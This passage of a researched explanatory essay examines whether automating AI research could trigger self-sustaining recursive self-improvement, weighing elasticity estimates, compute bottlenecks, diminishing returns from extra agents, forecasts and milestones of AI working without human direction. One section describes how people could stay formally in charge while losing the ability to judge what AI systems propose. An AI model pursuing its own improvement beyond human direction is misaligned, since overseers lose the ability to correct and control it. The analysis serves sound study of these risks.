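or about 9% a point. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive, since e^(16/6.5) ≈ 11.7. Anthropic's staff did report a twelvefold gain in the autumn, but with a newer internal model that presumably scores well above Opus 4.8, so the gain has to stretch over more points.

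### How easily the answer changes

The fourfold gain is probably too high, since it comes from staff's own estimates and covers only labour. By Redwood Research's formula, it would multiply research effort by only about 2.1, or 5% per ECI point. The calculation also combines staff ratings of Claude Mythos Preview with the 16 points for a different model, Opus 4.8.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose AI made research 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and 4 times after all 16. Each of the last eight points would then have added about 14%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

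The assumed pace of algorithmic progress matters just as much. They cite estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover every stage of making a model. If research inputs still triple each year and the other elasticity stays at 6.5, the threshold moves as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Needed per ECI point | Needed over 16 points |
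|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small scale) | 42% | 790 times |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier scale) | 18% | 19 times |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 15% | 12 times |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 13% | 9 times |
| 10 times (all stages) | 7% | 3.2 times |

With tenfold progress, the 9% from Anthropic's survey is already above the threshold. The growth in research inputs is uncertain too. The share of OpenAI's research compute that its coding agents use has increased 100-fold, which suggests that inputs may now be growing much faster than before. If inputs grow fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the threshold rises to about 23%.

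We can also estimate x without surveys. A better model is worth some number of extra copies of the old one, so x should equal the extra inference compute that one ECI point is worth, multiplied by inference's share of research spending. Research from 2023 implies that a point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more inference compute. Even at 30%, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold (0.3 × 0.51 ≈ 0.15). No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. This suggests that x is below the threshold, as their main estimate does, although the 2023 figures may not hold for current models.

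Two team members, both at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they find no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks.

### Research that has to wait for experiments

An agent can propose a new algorithm in seconds, but testing it means training a model. If research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, a thousand extra agents will soon lack the chips to test their ideas. If good planning can replace experiments, the same agents could speed up research a great deal.

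Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they could estimate the elasticity of substitution from how strongly the companies shifted towards compute. An elasticity above 1 means that labour and compute can largely replace each other, while one below 1 means that a shortage of either holds back overall progress.

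Whitfill and Wu's main model gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean compute is not much of a bottleneck. But frontier models have also grown, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

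How easily labour can substitute for experiments makes a large difference. Suppose AI makes a company's labour ten times as productive while its experiments stay the same, and both count equally at the start. Research effort then rises to 4.6 times its original level if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, 3.2 times if it is 1, and only 1.8 times if it is 0.5. In the last case, research effort can never more than double, however many agents the company adds.

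Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently. Still, Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier result in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

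Defenders of strong feedback reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson, who make the best-known case for a software-driven explosion, point out that this has happened throughout the history of AI. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model, the efficiency gain doesn't relieve the bottleneck, because a better algorithm increases the effective compute for experiments and for the final training run by the same factor. The company gets a better frontier model but can still run only as many tests near that model's size. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether researchers can trust small tests to predict the results of a large run. If AI got better at making those predictions, the bottleneck would loosen.

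How far AI can speed up the search for better algorithms depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft essay, treats possible algorithms as points in a landscape, where height is quality. If the heights are random, testing one point tells researchers nothing about the next, so they can only keep testing, and AI can't help. If the landscape has a hidden structure, a good reasoner can skip much of the searching. Scaling laws are one such structure, though an imperfect one.

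### Gains that appear only at scale

Training compute might also be a bottleneck. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold yearly estimate, implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions but could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scales.

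Researchers removed modern components from a small transformer, such as its optimizer or its way of encoding word positions, and measured how much more compute the model needed without them. Most of the changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, these changes and the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, accounted for a 7.9-fold difference in compute, although multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7.

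Gundlach's team then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. By extrapolating to larger models, they attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes matter more as compute grows.

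Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying more chips. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold each year, which would have increased the advantage of transformers even without new inventions. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers would gain less from their inventions than past trends suggest, and Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that efficiency works just like compute would fail.

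The experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the effect in frontier models is an extrapolation. The 2024 study found changes of this kind negligible, but it fitted a statistical model to published results, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained the networks under controlled conditions. Their evidence that some gains depend on scale is stronger than their evidence about how much those gains depend on it.

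Progress may also still be possible on fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work at large scales because they expected to have more compute, and could look for other kinds if they expected no increase. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, adds that if gains depend on scale, the same innovation might improve capability much more at a company with a large compute budget. Frontier companies already have such budgets, so they could benefit from new algorithms for some time after their compute stopped growing.

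### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Even if the product of the elasticities goes above 1, it may not stay there. AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others, and the parts it doesn't help with then take up a growing share of the compute. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a process that uses half of the compute ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement to the same process makes training only 9% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

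A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude. The largest early gains are likely to come where results are easy to check, so a company could see real acceleration for a year and still learn little about whether it will last. Another spurt could begin later if AI became useful for the part of the work that had been limiting progress.

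Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. A model could keep getting better at optimizing training code while improving no faster than before in medicine, law or running a business, perhaps because good training data are scarce in those fields. People outside AI research might then notice rapid progress in mathematics and software but little elsewhere.

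They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but a narrow one could spread. A system built only to optimize benchmarks might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after release, and either discovery would help with almost everything. This is one reason not to dismiss progress in automated optimization just because the tasks are narrow.

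### What more agents add

Running more copies of a model is the easiest way for a company to expand its research effort, but some evidence suggests that adding copies soon stops helping. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that help pick apples. The robots easily clear the low branches but can't reach the higher ones, so people still have to pick those.

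One agent might therefore match one person for a week while two agents fall well short of two people, because both agents look for the same easy improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum version of the note, puts an agent's contribution to an optimization problem at around a month of professional effort, based on a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026. After that, the agent needs a stronger model or better software around it. Each new model brings a one-time jump, after which it makes sense to spend money on people again.

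METR's speedrun experiment fits this pattern, since the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The result also matters for a feedback loop that the basic model leaves out. Capable models can make inference cheaper, as GPT‑5.6 Sol did at OpenAI, so that the same chips run more agents, which do more research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total feedback above the threshold even when the main loop alone is too weak. But it adds very little if extra agents soon stop finding anything.

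Feedback between generations of models could be strong even if each model runs out of improvements within its reach. If every new model can find improvements that the last one couldn't, and helps to produce the next model sooner, progress would come in steps and could still accelerate. The strength of the feedback depends on how much each model adds before it runs out. METR's test covered one small problem, so it can't show how much that would be in frontier research.

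In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, but he thinks each round loses too much to friction for improvement to become explosive. His first reason is that agents do well at improving one measure, while the best researchers combine many ideas without making the model worse at something else. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement about automated tuning during his doctorate, but the tuning never changed his job.

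Lambert also doubts that people can direct large numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working at once, but few can organize 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents could plan tasks for other agents, but he expects them to run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Companies also have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and he thinks they are unlikely to let AI systems experiment with it entirely on their own.

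The limit on directing agents already looks less firm than the limit on finding good ideas. Anthropic runs tens of thousands of agents at once, though no company has published how the value of the agents' work changes with their number. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line, but this doesn't prove him right. Each additional point takes a constant percentage increase in compute or efficiency, so a straight line on the ECI already involves exponential growth in the inputs.

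### The case for stronger feedback

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue the opposite in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They start from the point at which AI can do all AI research. Soon afterwards, they argue, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would speed up at once, and the question is whether it would then keep accelerating on the same chips.

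Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the formula behind this kind of analysis:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. A large β means that ideas quickly get harder to find, and a small λ means that additional researchers soon duplicate one another's work. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β).

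When AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 15% faster if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, but 13% slower if the two values are swapped. Full automation is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, contrary to what Good assumed in 1965. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, λ/β, at 1, the boundary between growth speeding up and slowing down.

Eth and Davidson argue that the real ratio could be high enough for the feedback to sustain itself. They also see possible workarounds for the months needed to train a model from scratch and for the cost of experiments. Their argument is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but the data behind it are thin. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper from the same research programme, acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on one set of estimates, by Besiroglu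 and others in 2024. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence on such returns as imperfect and mixed.

The feedback can sustain itself without full automation. If each ECI point added 20% to research effort while people still chose every goal and approved every result, the product in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would be 1 × 0.20 × 6.5 = 1.3. Because this is above 1, progress would accelerate by itself. Weak RSI could therefore be faster than a fully automated process with low returns.

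It would be hard to sustain this with a fixed division of labour, though, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually set the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology. It gets more research out of each unit of compute, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When the tasks depend on one another, more output on the automated ones is worth less and less, so the second effect matters more as automation proceeds. The model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reaches a similar conclusion for research in general, where the benefit depends on how many tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the 1995 model.)

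*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists data among the limits on software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad text probably gives only a one-time boost, but AI could keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning. The supply of these tasks is growing. Sunehag reports that in February 2026, nearly half of the new model-training projects at Scale AI, a data company, involved reinforcement-learning environments. If models learned to build good environments themselves, data would become part of the feedback loop and limit it less.

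### When revenue pays for more compute

So far the calculation has held compute fixed. In practice, better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data to build better models still. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate economic loop, which can work through the whole economy or through one company's revenue. This loop can raise capability without any new algorithms.

They haven't estimated its strength, but their figures allow a rough guess. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI has risen about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 7% per point. If better models caused all of that growth, and investment in training compute rose in proportion to revenue, this loop would contribute 0.07 × 6.5, or nearly 0.5. Adding the main loop's 0.56 would bring the total to slightly above 1.

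Those are generous assumptions. Revenue also grows because companies hire salespeople and customers get used to the products. Investors still supply much of the money, so spending could fall even while models improve, or rise before they do. The economic loop is also slower than the software one because it requires building chip factories, power supplies and data centres. The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The whole economy may also not grow fast enough to keep paying for larger investments.

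Whether the feedback is self-sustaining also depends on whether the analysis covers only the software or the whole business. A company whose software progress would slow on a fixed number of chips might keep accelerating by buying more with its revenue. Those chips are part of the feedback if the analysis includes the business, and an outside input otherwise.

### Delay and pass-through

Burtsev arrives at a similar threshold from a different direction, by asking whether a small improvement grows or shrinks as it passes through successive rounds of development. His condition is

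R = χ × a / σ > 1,

where χ is pass-through, a is the potential gain from better AI and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A company could cross the threshold without a better model. If a is 3 and σ is 2, a pass-through of 50% gives R = 0.75, while improving it to 80% gives R = 1.2. More efficient testing and integration would be enough.

Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5² = 2.25 times in a year, however many chips or researchers the company adds. With a delay of three months, the limit is 1.5⁴, or about 5 times. Long training runs and slow safety tests can therefore limit how fast progress accelerates, even if they don't prevent the acceleration.

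Progress can speed up without any change in R, so the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold, even if AI caused most of it.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, rises to slightly above 1 as pass-through improves, and falls again as progress gets harder. Although R is above 1 only briefly, the system reaches a chosen level of capability in 12.9 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. In another scenario, R never reaches 1, but the system still reaches the same level nearly three years earlier than it would without feedback. These scenarios illustrate how the model behaves and aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose their numbers without direct measurements of a, χ or σ.

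Feedback can also pass between companies, through published papers, shared software and people who change jobs. Suppose two equal companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Each company's gains would fade if it worked alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration. Even an accurate estimate from one company's internal records could miss this.

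## What would mark the passage to strong self-improvement, and when is it expected?

Under strong RSI, the work would continue without human direction. Faster progress alone wouldn't mark the passage from weak to strong RSI, because progress could become self-sustaining while people still choose every goal. In an April 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, METR's Ajeya Cotra offers a way to judge how close AI research is to continuing without human direction. She imagines removing all the people from a field and considers how much its output would fall.

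### Removing the people

If people were removed from any major sector of the economy today, output would fall by 100%. Farmers have seed drills and combine harvesters, but the machines would stand idle if nobody could do farm work. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which the loss would be less than 100%, because the machines could keep the work going by themselves, however slowly. "Parity" comes when removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress. Chess has already reached this point, since a person cannot improve a chess program's play by overruling it.

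The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra thinks harvests would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, yet they would still fall by 100% without people. An AI company could likewise depend heavily on its agents long before they could manage alone. Here are some invented figures for a company that makes 100 units of progress a year with both:

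| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 50 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 |

In the first row, AI doubles the company's progress but can achieve nothing by itself. The near-doubling METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with agents that haven't reached adequacy.

Cotra believed in April that AI agents hadn't reached adequacy. She expected them to get badly stuck, and progress to stop within weeks, if they replaced everyone in AI research. But she wasn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the frontier a little over several years. No company would hand over its research to find out, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

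A smaller trial would provide some evidence. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested watching for an AI system that trains a model with 7 billion parameters entirely by itself. Conitzer got some way towards this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and it did so from a single prompt, then tried several improvements when he asked for a better one. The new model was far weaker than the system that had trained it. To do frontier research adequately, agents would have to produce something better than existing models and then continue to the next improvement. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering but gave up on their research questions with most of their time left.

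To test for parity, a company would have to compare its progress without AI to its progress without people. OpenAI came close to running the first half of this test in September, when it stopped internal use of its frontier models. But it also stopped training, so nobody could tell how much of the lost progress was due to the missing agents. For the second half, a company could measure what its agents achieve during a staff holiday that lasts longer than the plans people made before they left.

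A sign of supremacy would be that projects go better when people stay out of them. The alignment study by Chen and colleagues doesn't show this, because starting from a human idea neither helped nor hurt the agents' performance.

Even at supremacy, a company could keep people in charge and accept slower progress. But people could also stay formally in charge while losing the ability to judge what they approve. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Judges may already be inclined to defer to such programs, although they know the subject well. Someone reviewing a superhuman system's case for building an even more capable one would find it much harder to object. A company could therefore slip into something like strong RSI without changing its rules.

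### Where the companies' thresholds fall

A model would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which would put it well past parity. It would also cross the threshold if it doubled the pace of progress, which it might do without even being adequate, as in the first row of the table. If Anthropic announced that a model had crossed the threshold, outsiders would need to know which condition it had met.

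By September, Anthropic had declared neither part of its threshold crossed, and OpenAI had placed its GPT-5.6 models below the "High" level for self-improvement in its framework. Each developer applies the test to its own models. Crossing Anthropic's threshold wouldn't automatically stop development.

Cotra has proposed a more precise test for full automation, which is met if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the 25% threshold is fairly arbitrary. The test puts full automation somewhat beyond parity.

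The researchers in the interview study disagreed about whether governments or developers should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response when AI crosses them. One said that a more concrete line becomes "more decoupled" from the danger it is meant to capture. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may have little to do with a runaway process. A line based on "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the danger itself, but that is hard to measure. Another researcher noted that a loose definition could cover even a compiler's optimizations. A line set too early could also block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. Five of the 25 researchers clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research a company has automated.

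### What the forecasts are about

Cotra warns that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. This makes published dates for automated AI research hard to compare.

The forecast closest to strong RSI comes from Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026), who in *Import AI 455* put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He defines this as a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave a 30% chance by 2027. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that could be told to make a better version of itself and would do so "completely autonomously".

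In that description, a person still directs the work, but only by giving a one-sentence order. The forecast is about what a system could do, and a company that had such a system might choose not to let it work alone. Clark expects the first complete example on a smaller model, perhaps within a year or two, because frontier models are much more expensive and require many people working very hard.

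Cotra's dates are closer to Clark's than they may look. In April 2026 she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Taken literally, that means about 2028, 2030 and 2031. The system Clark describes would have to build a whole successor, so it would be somewhat beyond bare adequacy, but it wouldn't have to match the contribution of human researchers. Two people could therefore agree on the whole forecast and still date the automation of AI research to 2028 and 2031, because they apply the phrase to different milestones.

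OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Investors and staff can learn from this target what the company is trying to build, but not how likely it is to succeed. As with the research intern, whether OpenAI meets the target could depend on how loosely it defines an automated researcher.

AI Futures, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will automate coding, which is only part of the work. Its forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of task they think a fully automated coder would need to handle. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median requirement, at an 80% success rate, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure his colleague Eli Lifland uses, the shorter requirement brings the date forward by

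log₂ 3 × 4.5 ≈ 7 months.

Changing the judgement about what coding requires can therefore move the forecast by more than half a year, even if the trend stays the same. The group had also revised its doubling times because new models stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024.

Definitions can also change between editions of a forecast. Cunningham records that *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that does the job of the best human researcher faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December, a related model required it to be 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents. A later date under the December definition wouldn't necessarily mean that forecasters expected slower progress.

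Some forecasts are only about the pace of progress and could come true with people still directing the work. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, estimates of the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029 ranged from 8 to 20%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that frontier progress will be a decent amount faster in 2026 than in 2025. Its writer had previously expected it to be slightly slower.

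| Source | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI could build its successor with no people involved | 30% by 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Cotra | Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research | About 2028, 2030 and 2031 |
| METR's pilot | Progress becomes three times as fast | 8 to 20% by 2029 |

Senior people at the companies have also made a joint statement, which doesn't predict a date. Import AI reports that the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. The signatories may well have good information about unreleased models. They also work for companies that benefit when investors expect rapid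 progress, although they asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace.

### Why it might take longer

Clark's argument relies mostly on benchmarks. In MLE-Bench, AI systems build machine-learning programs for 75 past competitions, and the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. PostTrainBench tests work closer to making a successor, because agents have to train small open models to do better on other tests. The leading agents scored 25 to 28% in spring 2026, while versions tuned by the models' developers scored 51%. Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and puts more weight on the overall trend.

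The trend could continue without AI systems becoming able to do the hardest parts of research. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, METR's Charles Foster describes an earlier benchmark of self-contained, easily checked tasks as an early warning sign, and says there is "a big gap" between it and real AI research. Scores can rise together on several benchmarks that share this weakness, so a consistent trend across them is weaker evidence than it seems.

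Clark agrees that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but like Anthropic he thinks most progress doesn't require them. If so, AI could advance without much creativity, though more slowly. This is plausible for making another model of the same kind, but less convincing for a long chain of successors, because existing methods may stop producing improvements.

Dean Ball gives a more detailed version of the doubt in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within current methods and 200 explore new ones. Agents can largely take over the work of the 800. Ball cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that such gains make each company's algorithms about four times as efficient every year. He considers it unlikely that ten times as many researchers would find ten times the gains, which would make the yearly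 improvement 40-fold. Agents might instead double the improvement to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold. In the worst case, human researchers were already finding nearly everything worth finding, and agents would only find the same things sooner.

The work of the 200 is harder to automate. Ball wrote in February 2026 that models often failed altogether at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas. A human researcher with a good idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to provide chips. Ball thinks arguments over who gets the chips will be much harder to automate than coding.

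He still expects some form of automation soon, and thinks a brilliant researcher with many automated assistants could test ideas at a rate that is impossible today. That would be a very productive kind of weak RSI, and it could last for years if models got better at routine work much faster than at choosing directions. But his description of the models' weaknesses is months old, and he noted that they were constantly improving at running multi-day experiments.

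### What 25 researchers expected

The interviews by Field and colleagues are useful because the interviewees explained their reasoning. The team invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found some interviewees through papers and conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Field read the transcripts and developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for several of the main comparisons.

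Seventeen researchers expected roughly the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally completes whole research cycles by itself. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would make every other risk worse by bringing dangerous capabilities sooner. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth.

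The researchers interviewed disagreed about the route to strong self-improvement. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and most of them thought having ideas would be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is recognizing which ideas are good, since models can already generate plenty. Later experiments with research agents support this view.

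Some company researchers explained the split by saying they had watched objections fail year after year. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, and the companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. So both groups' views partly reflect who joins them and what they gain from holding those views.

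When asked what would change their minds, eight mentioned better coding, including the ability to work alone for longer. One company researcher suggested watching for a 40-hour time horizon and guessed that it would take about five more doublings of four months each, which would have meant spring 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early 2026, and at the same doubling rate, time horizons would reach 40 hours in only about seven more months. A doctoral student proposed a harder test, in which an AI system comes up with a new post-training method and confirms that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Passing this test would be better evidence of research ability than a longer time horizon, because the AI would have produced both the idea and its validation.

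Outsiders may not see these milestones when they happen. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep in-house any models that can do AI research, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of all 25, for a more general trend towards internal use.) Those who expected internal use thought companies would want to deny competitors a useful tool and save scarce chips for their own research. Those who expected public release pointed out that companies need revenue to keep raising money.

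We can't infer from the study what share of AI researchers hold any of these views, because only 14% of those invited took part, and people who worry about automated research may have been more willing to spend an hour discussing it. The interviews also took place before coding agents took over most of the programming at Anthropic.

### Figures that would settle most of the dispute

Companies already have, or could collect, much of the evidence that these arguments lack. Cunningham and colleagues drew up a wish list of measurements that they think companies could feasibly publish. The ones that bear most directly on the strength of the feedback are:

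- Yearly research spending, divided among staff, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs agents. No public data exist on the last of these.
- The training compute of models released since 2024, which would help outsiders to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing.
- The extra research that people complete with a newer model compared with an older one, measured in a randomized trial.
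- The results that agents, people and mixed teams achieve on real training problems for the same money.
- The share of technical advances that come from AI.

The breakdown of spending is especially informative because it shows how much a company thinks each input contributes. If a company could get more research for its money by running agents than by running experiments, it would presumably move money to agents until the advantage disappeared. A company still learning to use agents may get the balance wrong, but its budget is still evidence of what it believes, because it has money at stake.

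The shares also determine how fast research effort is growing:

growth of effort = Σ (share of spending × growth of that input),

with growth on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that in one year a company's staff grows 2.5-fold, its experimental compute 3.3-fold and its inference for agents 20-fold. If agents take 1% of the budget and experiments get twice as much as staff, total effort grows about 3.1-fold. If agents take 10%, it grows about 3.6-fold. The same threefold gain in efficiency would then represent a lower return to research, and the contribution needed from each ECI point for self-sustaining acceleration would rise from about 16% to 18%.

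Giving agents a larger share of the budget also strengthens the feedback, because better models then improve more of the research. Even the most favourable 2023 figures imply that agents would need about half of the budget for the feedback to sustain itself, so a company would narrow the dispute considerably by publishing its agents' share.

It would also help to know whether experiments are a bottleneck. Companies could test this by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra chips, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose managers say doubling both would double their progress. If they expect almost no gain from doubling the researchers alone, more AI labour won't help much without more chips. If they expect about 50% more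 progress from doubling either one, labour and compute can largely replace each other.

These figures would show how strong the feedback is, but not how well agents would manage without people. To test that, a company could hand a small research programme to its agents for several months, including the choice of questions and the validation of results, and give a similar programme to a human team with the same agents and budget. Comparing the two would measure the agents' adequacy, which is now a matter of guesswork, and repeating the trial with each new model would show how quickly the difference was shrinking. The trial wouldn't settle when agents could run a whole company.
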